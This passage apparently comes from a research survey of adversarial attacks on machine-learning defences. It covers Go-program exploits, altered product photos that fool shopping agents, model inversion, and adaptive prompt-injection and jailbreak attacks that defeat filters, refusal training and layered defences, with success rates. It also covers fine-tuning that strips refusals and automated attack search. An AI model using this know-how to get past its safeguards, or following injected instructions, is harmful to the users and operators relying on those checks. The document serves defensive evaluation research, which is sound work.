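KataGo's developer introduced the first defence by starting at most a few tenths of a percent of the program's self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. More search helped it against new attackers, but did not stop them from winning. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, the attacker that won 65% of games when the program used 4,096 visits still won 27% when it used 65,536.

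The gift attack exploited a new weakness. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker against the current program and training the program against that attacker. With enough search, the final program beat all earlier attackers, usually more than 95% of the time. But the last attacker, trained after the program was finished, beat it in 42% of games with 65,536 visits. The attackers' rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Each of these differences was enough to make the program fail again, although people find them unimportant.

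This defence still made the program harder to beat. The separately trained attacker, using less than 5% of the program's total computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It almost never won at 4,096 visits, where the original attack had beaten the undefended KataGo in nearly every game. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them, so a known weakness takes relatively little computing power to fix. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough attacks might fully protect a Go program, but their nine rounds did not produce enough.

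The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer to test whether convolution caused the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, which works with small neighbourhoods, might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play, and it had the same weakness, so convolution is not necessary for it. The transformer even lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played it before. The 78% figure does not show that transformers are more vulnerable, because this one is a weaker player than KataGo. Self-play remains a plausible cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach a position that exposes a shared mistake.

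In a comment on an online version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attack on the transformer and the separately trained attack in the table were both cyclic attacks. On that view, most of the new attackers found new ways to exploit the same old weakness. This makes the result worse for the defences, because they had thousands of examples of that weakness to learn from.

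### Pictures that an agent reads

An AI agent that shops or browses for someone processes pictures supplied by strangers. A seller can alter a product photo so that the agent mistakes the product for something else. Unlike prompt injection, which plants instructions, this attack changes only what the picture appears to show, and the model's answer accurately reflects its mistaken reading of the picture.

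In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how well ordinary PGD examples transfer to commercial models in several tasks. They altered a photo of each of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine. Four models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, and named the person the attacker had chosen in 22% to 54%. In a single trial with a browsing agent, they replaced one product photo on a page of search results with an altered picture of a toy watch, and the agent recommended it.

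The attacks had limits. Zhang and colleagues chose suitable pictures by hand, and the changes were sometimes visible at high resolution. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack because the models could read it. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, so they had to alter the text regions too. Long answers could also reveal that the model was describing a different picture. But an attacker can test many versions in private and publish only one that works, so a defence that stops 95% of attempts may offer little protection.

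*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diffusion purifiers could protect such an agent. The agent used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and had to find a named product on a page with five product photos. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255. People could notice the change but still recognised the products.

A website may shrink and compress a seller's photo before the agent receives it, much as distance and light alter a printed patch. Five attacks made without allowing for these changes succeeded on a combined 41 of 60 pages, but on only 2 after the photos were halved in size, compressed and enlarged again. Attacks trained with random compression, rescaling, noise and blur succeeded on 37 pages before the same processing and 31 after it.

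The usual diffusion purifiers work on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking pictures to that size before purifying them lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points, even without an attack. Lin and colleagues instead purified overlapping tiles at the original resolution, which lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when they combined 20 purified copies per picture. With four copies the drop was 10.8 points, so the number of copies also matters, though much less than the resizing.

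Their main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise where the model's attention is strongest. They first tested it against an attacker who knew the agent's model but not the defence, then against one who computed gradients through the whole defence (accuracy in %):

| Defence | Accuracy lost without attack | Attacker unaware of it | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
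| The same, with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| One fixed noise level everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise only | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |

The purifiers kept far more accuracy than compression or plain noise, even under the adaptive attack. But that attack ran for only 60 steps, with two noise draws per step. On 20 pages, running it for 180 steps with an added restart lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points for the four-step purifier. Lin and colleagues report no such check for the version with more noise, so its 80.8% is the least certain figure in the table.

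Adjusting the purifier to the attack did not help. Removing the attention mask from Divide-and-Conquer lowered its accuracy against the unaware attacker by 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each input needs. It kept 56.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that did equally little harm to clean pages. SSNI's noise level hardly rose under attack because its estimator does not distinguish a smooth alteration from ordinary picture content.

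Text had protected the commercial models, but it was the weak point when the attacker had the model's weights. Lin and colleagues altered only the strokes of the letters, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and made the undefended model answer wrongly on 25 of 50 pictures. Altering an equal area without text worked on only 1 of 21. A model's ability to read may therefore be a better defence against transferred attacks than against white-box ones.

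### Reconstructing training pictures

In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to learn about the training data rather than make the model give a wrong answer. Suppose a company trains a classifier on private photographs of faces and an attacker obtains the classifier's weights. The attacker takes a generator G that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face, and adjusts z until the classifier labels G(z) as a particular person with high confidence. If the attack works, the generated face resembles that person.

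Leakage is usually measured as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, the evaluator, recognises as the right person. A better attack can only raise this share, so measured leakage is a lower bound on true leakage, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Some privacy defences make the classifier's gradients less useful to the attacker. Negative label smoothing, for example, trains the classifier to be overconfident. Smith, Torp and Breuer, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, adapted a standard attack by changing its loss and making its learning rate ten times larger. One of their two losses uses negative label smoothing itself. If p is the probability of the target person and C the number of people, the gradient of that loss with respect to the target's score is

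p − (1.05 − 0.05/C)

With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient is p − 1, which vanishes as the classifier becomes certain. With the new loss and 530 people, it is still about −0.05 when p reaches 1, so the search can continue. These are results on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs (reconstructions recognised, in %):

| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 96.9 |
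| Negative label smoothing | 10.5 | 69.2 |
| Trap-MID (plants false patterns for the attack to find) | 40.1 | 87.3 |
| TL-DMI (trains only the deeper layers on private data) | 15.1 | 45.9 |
| MID (limits information about the input) | 39.1 | 59.0 |

The original tests of negative label smoothing included both cross-entropy and a higher learning rate, but not together. The adapted attack also worked better on the undefended model, so part of the increase comes from the attack being stronger in general. All four defended models still leaked less than the undefended one.

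The effect varied in size. On CelebA, another dataset of faces, leakage with negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. When Smith and colleagues made the same changes to a second attack, leakage rose for only 3 of 13 models, though with negative label smoothing it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. Attacks on privacy defences, like attacks on other defences, evidently need to be adapted individually.

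The choice of evaluator matters as much. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with an ordinary evaluator and an adversarially trained one. Reconstructions from the undefended model scored 82.3% and 46.3% respectively, and those from a model with strong adversarial training scored 43.0% and 90.1%. Adversarial training therefore appears to roughly halve the leakage when measured with the ordinary evaluator and double it when measured with the adversarially trained one. Neither evaluator directly measures the privacy risk, which depends on whether a person would recognise the face.

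This affects the trade-off that Smith and colleagues describe, in which models that are more robust to adversarial examples leak more about their training data. A robust model has to rely on features that people can see, such as the shape of a nose, and a face generator can reproduce those features. Earlier researchers had found this trade-off in three defences and expected newer ones to avoid it.

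To test this, they fitted a formula that predicts leakage from ordinary accuracy and from robust accuracy at three tiny perturbation budgets. They fitted it on 16 models and checked it on 32 models with other defences or training methods. The typical prediction error on those 32 was 28 percentage points with the standard attack and evaluator, about 21 with the adapted attacks, 16 with the robust evaluator, and just under 16 with both.

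So most of the improvement came from the evaluator. An adversarially trained evaluator may favour reconstructions from adversarially trained models because both rely on similar features. Part of the measured relationship would then come from the choice of evaluator. The adapted attacks alone still improved the predictions, so the trade-off is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

Better evidence comes from a model trained to be as fragile as possible while staying accurate on ordinary pictures. It leaked only 5.8% on FaceScrub, and the adapted attacks did not raise that figure. Making a model less robust can therefore protect its training data, but few operators could accept a classifier that is fooled by tiny changes to a picture. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can protect the data without making the model this fragile.

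## Attacks on defences of language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing a label, and many now work as agents, which call tools to send messages, edit files or make payments. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an input to get the model to do something its developer has ruled out, such as explaining how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for someone else, who is usually the victim.

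### Why text is harder to search than pixels

Text, like the links of a graph, cannot change by the small steps that PGD takes. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between them. The attacker can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but a step along it rarely lands on a real token, and rounding to the nearest one may have a quite different effect from the step itself. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, too many to try one by one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that the best-known gradient method for text needs about 256,000 queries to optimise one string of that length, and they still consider such methods unreliable.

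Researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers nearly always let the attacker send any text, since any text might lead to a harmful answer. Without a limit, defences are hard to compare, and there is no defined region of inputs over which to certify robustness, as there is for images. Some successful attacks are also meaningless, such as when a model only repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied.

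Deciding whether an attack succeeded takes judgement, and researchers usually leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless. An attack may also fool the judge. A defence that uses the same judge as its filter would automatically get a perfect score. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent made the tool call that the attacker wanted.

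### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, choosing for each the attacks they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used gradients. Others used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, or an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote promising earlier attempts. The researchers also used human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

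| Group | Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
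| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | At least 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed every time |
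| Hidden check | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The benchmarks differ between defences, so the rows don't give a ranking.

Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 trained further to resist injections, did well in fixed tests but poorly in an adaptive one. Its designers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as managing a calendar while exposed to fixed injections meant to divert it. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% in their own fixed test, compared with 35% for the original Llama. Their adaptive search then succeeded in 96% of cases against Meta SecAlign and 100% against Llama. The typical successful search needed 37 queries against Meta SecAlign and 14 against Llama, so the training slowed the attacks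 somewhat but prevented few of them.

A fixed test may not measure the defence at all. AgentDojo's standard injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared perfect. The search succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues liken training-based defences to early adversarial training for images, which also used weak or fixed attacks and failed against new ones. Hidden checks depend on the attacker not knowing about them, contrary to Kerckhoffs' principle. Secrecy gave MELON only a little protection. On one model, the search succeeded against it 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it.

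For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results also show what each defence cost in usefulness (all figures in %):

| Defence | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 |
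| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 |

PIGuard resisted the search best, but it roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Some of that resistance may come from blocking so much text, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would survive if the filter raised fewer false alarms. The search ran only once per case, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better against every defence in the table.

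### People against automated search

Programs find adversarial images far better than people do, but with text, people still have an advantage. The search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours people, since a success by any entrant counted and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the entrants' advantage therefore probably came from their number and variety.

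*AutoPI* (2026), an automated attacker for prompt injection, looks for attacks that differ substantially from one another, because even an adaptive test can overstate a defence's robustness if it leaves out a whole attack technique.

A larger competition tested the models' own resistance. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 leading models of the time. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

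Entrants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas most real attackers would not. However, the number of successes rose steadily throughout the competition, with no sign that entrants were running out of attacks. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

Retries help attackers against language model defences, as they do against randomised image classifiers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. Some cases must therefore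 be much harder to attack than others, which an average per attempt doesn't show.

### Defences for agents, alone and in layers

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already tested eight defences on two agents built from small open models. Three of the defences were detectors, four changed the agent's input, and one was adversarial training. The attacker had the weights of both the agent and the defence. Across 100 test cases, adaptive attacks had success rates above 50% for every combination of agent and defence. One detector caught 61% of ordinary injections but only 1% of the adaptive ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

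With no defence, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on one agent and 9% on the other. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than this against defended agents, but they were also stronger, so the comparison does not show that the defences made the agents less safe. The study shows that an attacker can get past each defence, but not how much protection each one still gives.

An attacker needs much less access than that. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an automated attacker that did not know which defence was present and adapted its injections using only whether each one had worked. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success of a fixed attack near zero, but the adaptive attacker got past four of them. PIGuard, for example, stopped every fixed injection but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. The attacker did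 not get past the fifth, Progent, which restricts what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise an attack.

Designers often combine several defences, assuming that an attack that passes one will fail at the next. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems that look up documents before they answer a question. The attacker plants documents containing a false answer. The defence screens each document on arrival, ranks the retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and has three models from different companies compare answers. It cut the success rate of a known attack from 79% to 1%.

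They then changed only the formatting of the planted documents. All 500 passed the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% without any defence. The later layers failed together because they relied on the same retrieved documents. In one test, the three models' agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time, so their agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the defence to work if fewer than half of the retrieved documents were false, but the measured limit was about a fifth. They suggest that having a model answer from each document separately would make the answers more independent than using models from different companies would.

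Layered defences can still help when they examine different things. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), an adaptive attack lowered one injection detector's detection rate from 100% to 0%, but a combination of detectors caught all 20 of the same inputs. The attack targeted only that one detector, so the combination was not tested against an attack adapted to it.

### Filters that raise the cost of an attack

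Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some unskilled attackers. The best evidence that a filter can also slow down skilled attackers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that needs very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate classifier that needs more compute. The system evaluates each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

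Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions. After more than 1,700 hours, nobody had found one for the final system. The filter would have blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. Such a low rate matters for a commercial service. By contrast, filters tested by Nasr and colleagues halved an agent's usefulness.

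Earlier versions give some idea of how much each change helped. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries when separate classifiers judged questions and answers, and 2 in 226,000 when one classifier judged them together. The second result alone is too small to show an improvement, because at the old rate testers would find two or fewer about one time in five by luck. But a later version had 5 in 569,000, almost the same as the lower rate, so luck is a less likely explanation.

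Testers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for that later version either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The lack of a known universal jailbreak for the final system may therefore also depend on who tried to break it and for how long.

A jailbreak that gets past a filter can also make the model less accurate, because disguising the request and the answer makes the task harder. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. The large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

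These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues, whose search had access to each filter's confidence score. An attacker using a commercial service would not normally see that score, and has to find an attack that works on many questions rather than one. A filter can make finding such an attack slow and expensive without making it impossible.

### Defences against harmful fine-tuning

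A filter on the developer's servers does not help once the developer has published the model's weights. Anyone can then train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Several research groups have tried to build models that resist such training, and *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of these defences.

Twelve of them try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Many do this with a form of adversarial training in which the attacker changes the model instead of its input:

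minimise over θ:  max L(θ + δ),  with the maximum over all small changes δ

Here L is low when the model refuses harmful requests and remains useful, and δ is a change to its weights or internal activity. Other defences simulate a short attack during training and penalise the result:

minimise over θ:  L(θ) + λ · R(θ′),  where θ′ = the weights after the simulated attack

The penalty R is high if the simulated attack has made progress. The remaining three defences try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker gets a useless model.

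All fifteen are designed to resist a limited attack, but an attacker who has the weights decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues point out that defences of the first form above leave the harmful ability in place and only make it harder for training to move the weights away from a region where the model refuses, which enough training can still do.

To test this, they applied six of the defences to four open models and attacked each defended model with the same fine-tuning method at three strengths, for longer than the defences' own tests typically did. All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative than counting rises. On Llama 3.1 under the strongest attack, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527,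 and the undefended one at 0.528.

The defence VAA kept the harmfulness of the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but it had lowered Zephyr's score on general questions from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. With VAA on the model Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.241, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker gained little of use. Most of the other defences delayed the attack without preventing it. Each attack ran only once. The researchers tested six of the fifteen defences, so the others may do better or worse.

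*INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against a different way of removing refusals, also found that after even a short fine-tuning attack, seven defences scored within 0.07 of an undefended model, and four of those scored worse than it. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a newer defence kept 20% of its refusals after an attack in one run and 40% in another with the same settings. Small differences between such defences therefore mean little unless researchers repeat the experiment. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can publish a capable model's weights and rely on its refusals to last.

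### Limiting what injected text can cause

Prompt injection allows a different kind of defence, because the harm comes from what an agent does. Designers can accept that injected text will sometimes fool the model, and build the surrounding system to limit the damage the model can then do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to do this, each with its own gap or drawback.

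| Design | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can do nothing that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent decides on its actions before it reads untrusted text | The text can change what the actions contain |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
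| Two models | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text; the other reads it but has no tools | The information passed on may be false |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program in advance, which then processes the untrusted text | The text can change what the actions contain |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the agent has chosen an action | Only attacks in the prompt are covered |

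If someone asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss, an agent with a fixed plan will read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry, however persuasive, can't add a payment or a second recipient, but it can still change the email's content.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), develops this approach in a system called CaMeL. The agent writes a program from the user's request alone. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks whether a given action may use it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with no successful injections of the kinds it covers, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. Its designers also showed that information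 can leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stops with an error.

Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their experiments because the plan in most of their chosen scenarios did not depend on text the attacker controlled, so their attack was bound to fail. They add that these systems suit only a limited set of tasks. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the system will treat it as the user's own instruction.

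Progent is less strict and easier to add to an existing agent. It checks every tool call against a set of rules, but a language model writes those rules and can loosen them during the task. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, designed an adaptive attack on that model. Averaged over three kinds of task, Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under ordinary attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

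This is weak evidence on its own, because the agent used a small model and one of the three kinds of task had no successful attacks even without a defence. The researchers also suspect that their attack made the agent less likely to carry out the harmful action by disguising it as routine. But a different adaptive attack by Ma and colleagues also failed to get past Progent on one agent, which makes the result more credible. Neither test covers an attack optimised with access to the weights, or one that does harm using only permitted actions.

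The loss of usefulness may be larger outside benchmarks with simple tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on more open-ended tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that it found Progent and CaMeL had difficulty setting suitable rules and blocked legitimate work. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets what the agent reads determine its actions, for example by asking it to deal with the requests in an email. A fixed plan can't prevent these attacks, because the email has to influence what the agent does. The system can ask the user to approve each action, but people who receive many such requests tend to approve them without looking closely.

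## Automatic search for attacks on defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues took half an hour to break one of the seven graph defences they attacked, and three days to break another. A program that found such attacks automatically would let every designer test a new defence properly before publishing it. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences and concluded that nobody could write such a program, because each attack must be tuned to its defence. They sorted their attacks by theme, and even the most common theme, attacking the whole defence instead of a part of it, applied to only seven of the thirteen.

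But they also wrote that their attacks used only well-known techniques, and that earlier evaluations had failed because of poor methodology, not a lack of tools. This weakens their conclusion, because if the tools already exist, most of the work is choosing and combining them, and a computer can search through the combinations.

### AutoAttack

PGD users must choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removed both choices. Its Auto-PGD attack starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole range of allowed perturbations. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and more often after that. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best result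 has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

The new loss is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the correct label's score, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Like the ratio that an attacker could use against random scaling, it doesn't change when a defence multiplies all the scores by the same number, so large scores can't hide the gradient as they did in defensive distillation. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD left 79.67% accuracy with cross-entropy and 41.16% with a targeted version of the new loss.

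AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, aimed at any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces each of those nine labels.
4. Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

In AutoAttack, a picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein used it to test 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of the models, robust accuracy was lower than reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one. The model's designers had needed a PGD attack with 180 restarts to get their figure.

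Using several kinds of attack mattered. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack but 0% under the second. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB did not lower accuracy, while Square Attack alone lowered it from 79.28% to 20.44%. All four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, still far above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues had reached with an attack designed by hand.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack, but it became the standard one. It requires no expertise, takes about as much computing time as the average evaluation did before, and gives figures that are comparable across papers. RobustBench adopted it for its leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

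### A masked and randomised ensemble

AutoAttack had overstated the robustness of defences with dummy classes, diffusion purifiers and MeanSparse. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa examined a more extreme failure in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (final version 2025). They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. The denoiser is fully differentiable and hardly changes the image, yet it strongly masks the gradient.

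They also built ensembles that choose at random among three such models for each query. Their adaptive attacks relied on the front end doing almost nothing. They either used BPDA with the identity as substitute, or made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and transferred them. These are results on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8/255 (accuracy in %):

| System | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
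|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with front end | 91 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three | 91 | 70 | 3 |
| Adversarially trained classifier with front end | 95.2 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Random choice of three | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

The classifiers in the last two rows were trained against a budget of only 2/255. An accuracy of 90.8% would have put the last ensemble far above the RobustBench record of 73.71%.

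The first row shows AutoAttack working as intended. Its gradient attacks left 75% accuracy, but Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients, fooled the model almost every time. Random choice then disables Square Attack too, because the scores change from one query to the next for reasons unrelated to the attack. Averaging over the random choices, the usual solution, doesn't help here because the gradients being averaged are masked. Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Random ensembles of three different architectures without front ends kept only 29% to 47% accuracy against it, slightly below the average of their members under PGD.

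AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, but it contains only gradient attacks, so the researchers added Square Attack. RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding randomised models. That rule would not exclude the single adversarially trained model in the third row, which is deterministic and differentiable, yet AutoAttack overstated its accuracy by 26 points.

Automatic checks for masking may not help much either. *Auto-ART* screens models before attacking them, partly by checking for a 15-point gap between white-box and black-box results. This check would probably have found nothing wrong with the last ensemble, where the gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy and adding Square Attack lowered it only to 90.8%. A better clue was that accuracy under attack never reached zero as the budget grew, even when the attack could replace the whole picture. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025),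 which benchmarks attacks, also warns against relying on ready-made implementations without validating them.

### Searching over attack components

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks against every defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, instead search for an attack that suits the defence. Their tool searches over eight basic attacks, the settings of those attacks and a range of losses. It can also change the network used to compute gradients, by removing a layer or by applying BPDA with one of three substitutes, but it always checks the resulting images on the original defence.

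The tool first tries every possible change to the network with one standard attack. It then tests 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 pictures, keeps the best quarter, retests those on more pictures, and repeats this narrowing until one combination remains. It then searches in the same way for a second and a third attack, using the pictures on which the earlier attacks failed.

Yao and colleagues tested 24 defended models. For ten of them, the search found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of pictures compared with AutoAttack. For five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the two methods differed by less than 0.1 points. The search therefore helped most with unusual defences, where experts had previously had to design attacks by hand. Three cases allow a comparison with such attacks (robust accuracy in %):

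| Defence | AutoAttack | Search | Hand-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| Detector broken by Tramèr and colleagues | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |
| Detector based on the model's confidence | 77.64 | 26.87 | 31.6 |

For the first defence, Yao and colleagues removed the kind of attack known to work, to test whether the search could find another. For the last, the search beat the designers' own adaptive attack, but it needed a sequence of eight attacks. With the usual three, the defence's robust accuracy was still 39.54%.

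The result also depends on how much computing time the search gets. Against one defence that masks gradients, the search left 63.56% accuracy under the usual time limit of 3 seconds per picture for each attack. A 30-second limit reduced this to 17.70%, but the search took about 26 hours and the final attack another 38. Yao and colleagues accept that their tool can only combine what experts have put into it, and they expect experts to keep inventing new kinds of attack.

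### Language models that attack published defences

A language model that can write code isn't limited to a fixed list of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models could do the whole job of breaking a defence. The researchers started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a research archive over ten years. A simple classifier reduced these to about 10,000, and GPT-4o then narrowed them to 1,652 that might propose defences. The researchers picked 211 of these that differed enough from each other and had public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers.

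They added 24 published defences that the creators of an online course had rewritten as easy-to-read exercises. The attacker gets each defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures within the usual budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy without an attack.

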